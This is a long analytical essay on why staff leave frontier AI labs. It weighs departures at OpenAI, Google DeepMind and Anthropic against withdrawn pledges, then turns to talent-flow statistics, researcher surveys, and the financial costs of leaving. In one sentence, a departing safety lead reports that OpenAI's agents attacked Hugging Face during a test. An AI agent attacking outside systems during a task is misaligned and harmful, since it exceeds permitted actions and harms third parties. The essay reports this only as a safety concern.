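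Kokotajlo did have specific complaints. He said that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what was fit to publish. He also called the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", in which the labs' voluntary commitments would become a template for law. But OpenAI came out against the bill in August 2024, four months after he quit, so its opposition can't have caused his resignation, even though it fits his reasons for leaving. People keep collecting evidence for a decision after they have made it, and an interview given months later will mix that evidence with their original reasons.

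Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left by that August. Goldman names eight who left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo suspected that their reasons were similar to his own, which were that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. When Schulman announced his move to Anthropic, however, he wrote that a lack of support for safety research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He may have been tactful, but by his own account he did not leave in protest.

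Losing nearly half a group within months is striking, but the estimate includes no comparison with OpenAI's other researchers over the same period. Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar projects on other teams, so not everyone who left the team stopped doing this kind of work.

OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record on both capability and safety, and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. In May it had set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security, and in August it put Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, on its board. Several leading researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that concern about AI threatening humanity was overblown. Someone who agreed with them could see moving staff and chips to present-day models as faithful to the mission,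 and the missing computing power as a broken promise but hardly a reason to resign.

### Pledges that labs withdrew

A lab can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a Google colleague defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

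Google later signed an agreement with the Pentagon covering classified AI work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in July 2026 and said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, Turner said he had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement. Apart from the Superalignment case, this is the clearest example of someone resigning after an objection failed. The only evidence of Turner's efforts is his own account, but the number of colleagues who objected makes it easy to believe.

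More people resigned in October, including the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who left over military contracts that Google already had. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her reasons with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned from the unit or were about to.

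By the time Google signed the contract, its principles no longer ruled out such work, so signing did not strictly break them. The lab's remaining mission, to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, does not mention military work, and both the company and the people who left can claim to be following it. Staff who joined before 2025 have a stronger complaint, because they took their jobs under a rule against weapons that Google later changed.

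Anthropic has made a similar change. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. By September 2026 it had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). The newspaper describes the pledge as part of Anthropic's charter, but the 2023 commitment was in a company policy, which is easier to revise than the certificate of incorporation that states Anthropic's public purpose.

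This was one of the few promises by a frontier lab that specified both a condition and a consequence. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, anyone who had accepted lower pay because of the pledge lost part of what they got in return, even if Anthropic kept it for as long as it was in force. It is harder to show that the change made anyone leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just left Anthropic with a warning about the race to build self-improving AI when The Straits Times ran a story about him. A photo caption beside the story mentions the change but does not give it as his reason for leaving.

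### Leavers who named no broken promise

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led a team that worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI, and OpenAI moved its members to other departments when he left. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated the exit as raising serious questions about the company's culture and direction. Brundage gave a milder explanation, saying he expected to have more impact in the nonprofit sector, where he would have more independence and "more of an ability to publish freely". He added that OpenAI had offered to support his work.

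Some observers inferred that Brundage left over OpenAI's restructuring, a plausible reason but not one he gave. In the month he resigned, OpenAI was trying to become a more conventional for-profit company to satisfy the investors in its latest funding round. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage said that he had been concerned, because its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, but that he had come to accept the idea. His comment makes the inference reasonable, but it also shows that he had accepted one such change before. Judging by his own words, he wanted to publish more than OpenAI would let him, which is a mission mismatch only for someone who thinks the mission requires openness.

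Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had been at OpenAI for about two years, resigned in February 2026 in an essay for the New York Times. The radio station KFGO quotes her "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT and its "potential for manipulating users". OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. The two statements are compatible, since Hitzig was writing about what advertising might lead to and OpenAI was describing its present rules. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, which is far from a promise to do without it. Of OpenAI's written commitments, its early aim of independence from financial return best fits her complaint, but the company had already dropped that aim from its mission statement.

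In the same month OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, 16 months after forming it, and moved its members into other groups. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) presents this as the company removing the people responsible for putting safety first. The site is anonymous and hostile to OpenAI, and it wrongly claims that the Charter promises to "prioritize safety over benefit". A reorganisation is weak evidence by itself. Some members of the Superalignment team continued similar work elsewhere in the company after OpenAI dissolved it, and the same may have happened here. A better reason for concern is that OpenAI broke up Superalignment, Brundage's group and Mission Alignment in under two years, each time leaving no team with the same responsibility.

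Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic the same week Hitzig's essay appeared. He posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, and wrote that he had seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped him with people who had just left OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that key safety staff were leaving over ethical concerns while their employers rushed out products. That may be true of the group, but Sharma's letter adds little support for it because he did not say which of Anthropic's decisions he had in mind.

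David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, was much more concrete, though he too named no broken promise. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. One of his examples was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test.

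In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning but judged that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

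OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models. It said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The week the essay appeared, it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests. Robinson could answer that a company that finds the problem in its final tests is still working by trial and error. His complaint was about the company's habits, and one cautious decision is not enough to judge it.

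A few departures had even less to do with the particular employer. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels quit Google DeepMind in September 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026). Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing research on keeping AI under control, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. These would be reasons to leave any frontier lab, even one that had kept all its promises.

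### When the two sides dispute the exit itself

Employers and employees sometimes disagree about whether the employee resigned. The best-known case is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru replied with a list of conditions and said that if Google could not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she said that it had fired her.

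Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper fell below the company's standard for publication because it ignored relevant research. Gebru and many of her supporters thought Google was censoring the criticism it had hired her to provide. Google had not promised in writing to publish whatever its ethics researchers found, but a company that recruits people to study the harms of its technology implies that it will tolerate their findings. Gebru's case tested that implied commitment several years before the disputes at OpenAI. She had threatened to leave as part of her objection, and Google treated the threat as a resignation.

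OpenAI has had similar disputes. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three more people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Fired by OpenAI, three safety researchers publish an open letter* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing confidential material with an outside safety evaluator without following procedure.

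The three denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. The company was still writing its policies for that investigation while the work was under way. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because the IT department had not removed an old permission, and that she reported it within minutes.

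Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because that depends on internal rules and messages that neither side has published. Korbak and colleagues did point to one promise that outsiders can check. On 12 September Altman had publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and the three feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to back out.

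They also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". If their description is accurate, the dismissals will also distort the record of later resignations. Staff who are afraid to object will leave without objecting, and their departures will look like ordinary job changes to outsiders.

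### What stated reasons can establish

The table sorts the main cases by whether the lab had made a written commitment and what happened to it.

| Departure | Commitment at issue | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | Insiders report a large shortfall, though the terms were vague |
| Turner and Liguori, Google DeepMind, 2026 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance against international norms | Google withdrew it in 2025 |
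| Gebru, Google, 2020 | None in writing; an implied freedom to criticise | Google blocked a paper, and the two sides dispute why |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | None in force; an old aim of independence from financial return | OpenAI had already dropped it |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | No single promise | He lost trust in the leadership |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | None named | He wanted independence |
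| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | None named | He described a general difficulty in living by one's values |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | None named | He judged the company's working habits unsafe |

Only Leike's case combines a published number, evidence that he valued it before any quarrel, and confirmation from several other people that the lab fell short. The other cases may involve equally serious failings. Someone who loses trust after watching managers for years may know more than someone who can cite a single missed target. But a colleague who watched the same managers may have come to trust them, and an outsider has no good way to tell which of the two is right.

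Even a sincere explanation can be wrong. A researcher who is tired, has quarrelled with a manager and has a good offer elsewhere may settle on the broken promise as the reason for leaving, because it makes the best sense of a decision with several causes. It is also the most flattering reason available. Like the hypothetical Ana, such a researcher could leave out the money without lying.

People who leave also have reasons to keep their complaints private. They often still own shares in the company, have friends there and may need its goodwill. Under OpenAI's exit contracts, they could at one time lose their shares for criticising it. A warm farewell may therefore hide a serious disagreement. Sutskever praised OpenAI when he left, but he had voted to dismiss its chief executive six months earlier, so it is hard to believe the praise was his whole opinion. Outsiders cannot correct for the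 bias in public statements just by discounting the complaints.

What a person did before leaving is usually better evidence of why they left than what they said afterwards. A dated memo, a refused request for chips or a colleague who remembers the argument can show that the objection came before the new job. Kahn's sources provided this kind of evidence for the Superalignment team. Brundage's 2019 comment is a smaller example, since he made it long before he had a departure to justify.

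People who leave without giving reasons are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to generalise. About 14 safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2024. Suppose four of them had published their reasons, and all four had blamed the company's neglect of safety. Even if they had described their motives perfectly, the share of the whole group who left for that reason could be anywhere between 29% and 100%. Asking those four for more detail would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the other ten.

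Those who left silently may also have had complaints. Google DeepMind employees said in October 2026 that they were afraid to criticise the company's military work because doing so might harm their careers, according to *Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest* on the Israeli news site ynet (Wullman, 2026). Some people who shared Liguori's objections have probably left for another job and told their colleagues that they wanted a change.

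## How many leave, where they go and what they say in surveys

People who leave a lab without explanation usually still update their online career profiles, so analysts can count them along with those who speak publicly about leaving, and see where both groups went. The profiles don't show why people left. Learning what most AI researchers think about resigning requires surveys, and there are a few.

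### How career profiles become counts

Analysts measure talent flow between employers using public profiles, often from LinkedIn, in which people list their employers, job titles and dates. They match the listed employers to companies, select the relevant jobs by title, and count a move whenever two consecutive jobs in a person's history are at different companies.

Some profiles are out of date or incomplete, and others are accurate but misleading about timing. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces non-compete clauses that keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while it continues to pay them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). A researcher who resigned over a decision in January might not join a competitor until the following January, and by then an analyst would have no reason to connect the two events.

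Job titles also don't always separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers, since "member of technical staff", a common title at AI labs, covers both. Profiles don't show whether someone resigned or was dismissed. They also don't show reassignments within a company, like those of OpenAI's Superalignment staff.

### Arrivals, departures and retention

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Zeki counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical staff. The count therefore probably excludes policy specialists such as Kokotajlo and Brundage. It may also have missed some people in the roles it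 counted, because Zeki relied on public information.

Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves. At DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, when the lab was still hiring more people than it lost.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers to help the start-ups it funds with hiring, published an earlier set of figures in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). The report's retention rate is the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who stayed at the company for at least two years. SignalFire calculated it from LinkedIn profiles for 2023 and 2024.

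| Lab | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% (whole company) |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

DeepMind has the lowest ratio in the table but the second-highest retention rate, partly because the retention figure is about two years older. The ratio, unlike the retention rate, also depends on hiring. A lab that loses 100 of its 1,000 researchers has a ratio of 2 if it hires 200 and a ratio of 10 if it hires 1,000, although its researchers are equally likely to leave in both cases.

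Zeki's growth figures make it possible to remove most of this effect. A lab grows by the number of people it hires minus the number it loses, so

departures as a share of opening headcount = growth ÷ (ratio − 1)

Since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. At these rates and the 2025 ratios, Anthropic would have lost about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year (152 ÷ 21) and OpenAI about 21% (97 ÷ 4.7). These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover only one. But they suggest that faster hiring is not the whole reason for Anthropic's lead.

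A lab that doubles in size each year also consists largely of recent recruits, who have had little time to leave. SignalFire's measure avoids this problem by following each person for two years. Over that period OpenAI lost 33% of its recruits and Anthropic 20%, a real difference but a much smaller ratio than 22 to 5.7.

Anthropic's recruits in that sample also joined early in its history. Only people who joined by the end of 2022 could have completed two years by the end of 2024, and the company was then less than two years old and had not yet released a successful product. These early recruits probably cared more about its purpose than later ones did, though their shares gave them another reason to stay.

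SignalFire credited Anthropic's retention to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a lack of "title politics" and the popularity of its model Claude among developers. It did not list the safety mission or test any of these explanations. Nolan added that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some engineers, but gave only one example, Jan Leike, whose reasons were already public.

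### Adjusting the flows between labs for size

SignalFire also reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. These ratios don't necessarily show which lab's mission engineers prefer, because a small lab has few people to lose and a fast-growing lab hires from many employers.

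Suppose a large lab employs 4,000 engineers and a small one employs 1,000. In one year, 80 engineers move from the large lab to the small one and 10 move the other way. That year the small lab fills 1,600 posts and the large lab fills 1,200.

| | Large lab to small lab | Small lab to large lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who moved | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| Share of the first lab's engineers who moved | 2% | 1% | 2 to 1 |
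| The same share for every 1,000 posts the destination filled | 1.25% | 0.83% | 1.5 to 1 |

After both adjustments, engineers in the example still prefer the small lab, but only slightly. The second adjustment may overcorrect, because a lab that people want to join can fill more posts, so its hiring rate is partly a result of its appeal.

SignalFire did not say whether its ratios compare numbers of people or shares of each lab's staff, though the phrase "times more likely" suggests shares. If so, only the adjustment for posts applies, and 8 to 1 would become 6 to 1 with the hiring figures in this example. SignalFire did caution that some of the flow was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

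Zeki found that, of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The same caution applies here, because Anthropic was expanding so quickly that it might have come first even if the leavers had no preference. At least 60% of the leavers joined direct competitors, which fairly strongly supports the view that exits spread know-how between labs. The figures do not distinguish those who went on to do safety research.

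### Open research at Google DeepMind

DeepMind used to brag that nobody ever left, according to Fortune (2026). It appealed to academics partly because they could pursue long-term scientific questions and publish the answers. Although its stated mission does not promise open research, scientists inferred that promise from what the lab did, especially from published breakthroughs such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

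In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The lab now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

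A former researcher said DeepMind had come to care more about products and less about "getting research results out for the general public good", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The limits on publishing are also easy to defend commercially, since Google's openness had helped its main rival.

The lab also moved people from open-ended science to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the more research-minded staff had begun looking elsewhere, many of them to start their own companies. He also observed that DeepMind's ratio worsened as it tightened its publication rules.

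The timing is limited evidence because Zeki's two figures are more than three years apart. Without the quarters in between, nobody can tell whether the fall began before or after the new rules. The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also have been unusual for DeepMind, because Google merged its Brain group into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted Brain's researchers as arrivals that quarter.

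Zeki found that 13 of the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left, which Nolan calls heavy losses. Engineers at a dozen large technology companies leave at a rate of about 9% a year, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). At that rate, a group of 29 would lose about 11 people in five years, so losing 13 is close to normal in number, even if some of them, such as the Nobel laureate John Jumper, were exceptional.

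The data on specialisms do not clearly show a flight of scientists either. DeepMind made gains in machine learning for science and in robotics. Nolan reports a net loss in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But these are shares, so DeepMind could still have gained specialists if it hired more people than it lost. With 200 hires and 100 departures, for example, it would have hired about 31 of these specialists and lost about 19. DeepMind may have lost its most experienced specialists in these areas, but it probably did not end up with fewer of them in total.

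In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports many other reasons DeepMind staff gave for the departures, including aggressive recruiting by richer rivals, the chance to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public, and frustration at falling behind. Gemini 3.5 Pro, meant to be Google's most powerful model, had missed three release dates. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Others complained that Demis Hassabis was rarely visible and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the lab to become its chairman. Google denied that power was shifting or that Hassabis had been absent.

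Some of these complaints conflict. A scientist who joined to do open research would have liked less pressure to improve Gemini, while the engineers frustrated at being behind blamed Google for neglecting AI coding tools and wanted more attention to products. A manager could not have satisfied both groups, but a count of departures combines them.

Google's contract with the Pentagon is a third source of discontent, more closely tied to the stated mission. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that, according to sources, the deal came up often in exit interviews. Google denied that people were leaving in large numbers because of it. The company said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

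Google's statement and Zeki's figures could both be true. A ratio of arrivals to departures falls when hiring slows, even if departures don't rise. Google was also describing AI staff across the company up to June, before chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other prominent researchers left in August.

Where people went is a crude test of these motives. The 14% who went to OpenAI are unlikely to have left over the Pentagon contract, because OpenAI signed a similar military agreement. The 25% who went to Anthropic might have, since Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But Anthropic's shares were also the most sought after, which may have attracted them. A wish to publish freely is a poor explanation for moving to OpenAI, since Brundage left OpenAI partly to publish more freely.

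The loss of open research may still have mattered indirectly. A scientist who once turned down offers from rivals because DeepMind let her publish has less reason to refuse them once that permission ends. This probably happened to some long-serving researchers, but the data don't show how many.

### The wider market for AI workers

The history of AI hiring makes DeepMind's decline as an employer less surprising. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left was AI work.

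AI hiring became much more concentrated. Among companies that hired at least one AI worker from another firm, the top tenth received 55.8% of these moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers the share stayed at around 83%, so the gap narrowed but AI hiring remained less concentrated.

Hiring AI workers also helped companies attract more of them. Li and colleagues estimate that an American company with ten times as many past AI hires as another would attract about eleven times as many new ones. For other workers, it would attract about nine times as many.

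Yet the leading companies kept changing. Li and colleagues scored each company with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from others with high scores. In the United States, 72.6% of the top tenth in the market for AI workers kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the market for other workers. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%, and in Southeast Asia 32.0% and 79.8%. Some of the difference may be chance, because there are fewer AI moves, so a handful can change a company's rank.

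Companies that rose in this ranking tended to be worth more the following year, even after Li and colleagues controlled for the number of AI workers at each company. One explanation is that recruits bring useful knowledge. Another is that companies with good prospects attract both investors and researchers, which would also explain why rising in the ranking was linked less strongly to earnings than to company value.

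The study's data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, because coverage of job moves gets worse after that. They include only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and they count DeepMind as part of Google's parent company. The study therefore shows that leading employers of AI workers often lost their lead before the current race began, but it cannot show how the frontier labs' missions affected anyone's move.

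DeepMind's recent hiring in its home region fits that pattern. It made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 and 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall in share that Zeki found for any major lab in any region. An employer's share can fall because competitors have arrived, even if it hires as many people as before and hasn't disappointed its staff.

### What researchers say they would do

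The most relevant survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed a given kind of military work what they would do if their own organisation took it on.

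If asked to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid taking part in it, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

These answers are predictions about a hypothetical event that many respondents were unlikely to face. People who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who did not, and few universities are likely to build autonomous weapons. The question also combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Of the nearly 600 Google employees who protested against the Pentagon contract, only a few are known to have resigned over it. This suggests that far fewer people resign than say they would, though the comparison is loose because the contract allows any lawful government use and is not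 specifically for autonomous weapons.

A survey of people in industry found much less willingness to resign. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies and received 160 responses (4%). Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

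Aiken and colleagues then described one of several possible contracts to each respondent and asked what they would do if their employer bid for it. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common answers. The most common were asking to join the project (36%), doing nothing (24%) and avoiding the work (20%). Willingness to take part varied widely by project, though the groups were small. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86%) were willing, compared with 8 of the 19 (42%) who read about headsets for American soldiers.

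The two surveys' results differ partly because one covered a headset for soldiers and the other covered autonomous weapons. The respondents also differed. A survey of employees at a company with military contracts may miss the people who objected most strongly, because they left or never applied.

A later and larger survey by the research organisation RAND also found many technology workers willing to do defence work, according to *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, from CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Aiken and colleagues worked. RAND received responses from 1,178 people, only 1.1% of those it approached. The larger sample does not help much if these people differ from those who didn't reply.

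Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. Respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other companies, and Facebook least among the American ones. They trusted scientific associations more than any of these companies. Respondents to the survey by Aiken and colleagues trusted their own employer and universities most. Both surveys predate almost every dispute described here, and employees who distrust their employer are less likely to still work there when surveyed.

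Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers what they had actually done. They advertised on social media, message boards and a programming site, received 115 responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. Because participants volunteered, there is no response rate and the results cannot show how common any experience is, but they help show how the process unfolds.

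Engineers usually resigned only as a last resort, after a manager had rejected a technical fix or a compromise. Before that, some asked for another project, deliberately did poor work or threatened to quit. Several who considered leaving felt unable to because of money or a work visa. Leaving often changed nothing. One respondent reported that "the company hired someone else" and wished he had taken the contract and done it badly. In a few cases, the engineer was so important to a struggling project that it probably ended when he left. This is more likely to happen at a small firm than at a frontier lab.

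Surveys of software workers in general suggest that many have ethical qualms about their work but fewer refuse to do it. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 68 of 181 respondents (38%) said they had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical. A 2024 survey of 421 developers, reported in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), found that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. Few of these people work at frontier labs, whose staff can find other jobs more easily and may have joined for the mission.

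### Surveys of lab staff and leavers

There is much less evidence from inside the frontier labs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, interviewed current and former lab employees. In *Call on AI Companies*, it reported that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system for reporting problems. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. Some expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. An organisation that campaigns for whistleblowers is likely to hear from people with such worries, so the interviews show that some employees distrust these systems but not how many do.

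The initiative (AIWI) has also invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about how their companies handle concerns. It plans to publish a report without comparing or ranking the companies. Staff should therefore be less tempted to flatter or punish their employer, but the results will not show whether they trust a lab more when it has a strong legal commitment to its mission.

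There appears to be no representative survey of why people leave frontier labs. The surveys of researchers asked what people would do, and Widder and colleagues heard only from engineers who volunteered. The labs have better evidence in their exit interviews, though an employee who wants a good reference may not be frank. Google could have answered the claim about its Pentagon contract by publishing how many departing employees mentioned the contract and how many called it their main reason for leaving.

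An independent researcher could do better by combining career profiles with a survey. The profiles supply a nearly complete list of technical staff who left each lab in a given year. The researcher could draw a random sample from that list, promise anonymity, and ask each person why they left, what offers they held and whether they had objected before leaving. The response rate would have to be far higher than the 1% to 4% that the defence surveys achieved, and some former staff would worry about what their contracts allowed them to say.

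## What it costs to leave and to speak

People who leave a frontier lab give up income, unvested shares and any say in the lab's work. If they also criticise the lab, they may break a contract, face a lawsuit or put off their next employer. The losses from leaving affect how many people go, and the added risks of speaking affect how much outsiders learn from them. If staff lose little by leaving but risk a lot by speaking, a lab can lose many unhappy people and face hardly any public complaint.

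### Shares, income and visas

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares, which employees come to own gradually under a schedule called vesting. Under a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the shares vest after the first year and the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical researcher, joins with a grant of shares worth $4 million and resigns after two and a half years. She keeps shares worth $2.5 million and forfeits the other $1.5 million. If the shares have risen tenfold since she joined, she forfeits $15 million. Leaving therefore costs more at a more successful lab, even if managers do nothing to keep people.

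Vested shares can also be a problem if their owner can't sell them. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares, a huge part of his wealth, that he could not sell until the company went public and a further waiting period ended. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (*‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026). Both the shares and his new company, which sells training data to the frontier labs, gave him financial reasons to keep quiet. He still said publicly that those labs were overvalued, and advised former colleagues to sell when they could.

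Some people who leave risk their visa status or influence as well as money. A researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A competing lab can sponsor a visa quickly, while a small nonprofit may find it harder, so the rule probably steers some researchers towards rivals. Influence is also hard to recover, so a safety researcher may stay just to keep arguing against risky releases.

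### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and over 1.1 billion other share awards. The options let employees buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, and the company sold its shares to investors at $83. At that price, the employees' holdings were worth close to $250 billion.

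*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average Anthropic employee's holding at over $40 million. The typical employee has much less, because a few hundred early recruits pull up the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the median employee at only a little over $10 million, still enough to live on without a salary.

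The listing also makes leaving more affordable for employees with stock options. Companies often give people who leave about 90 days to use their vested options. An employee with 100,000 options at $2.91 would have to pay $291,000 for shares worth $8.3 million, and might owe tax on the gain of about $8 million. Before a listing, she may have no way to raise that money by selling shares, so she may have to stay or let the options lapse. Once the shares trade freely, she can sell some to pay for the rest.

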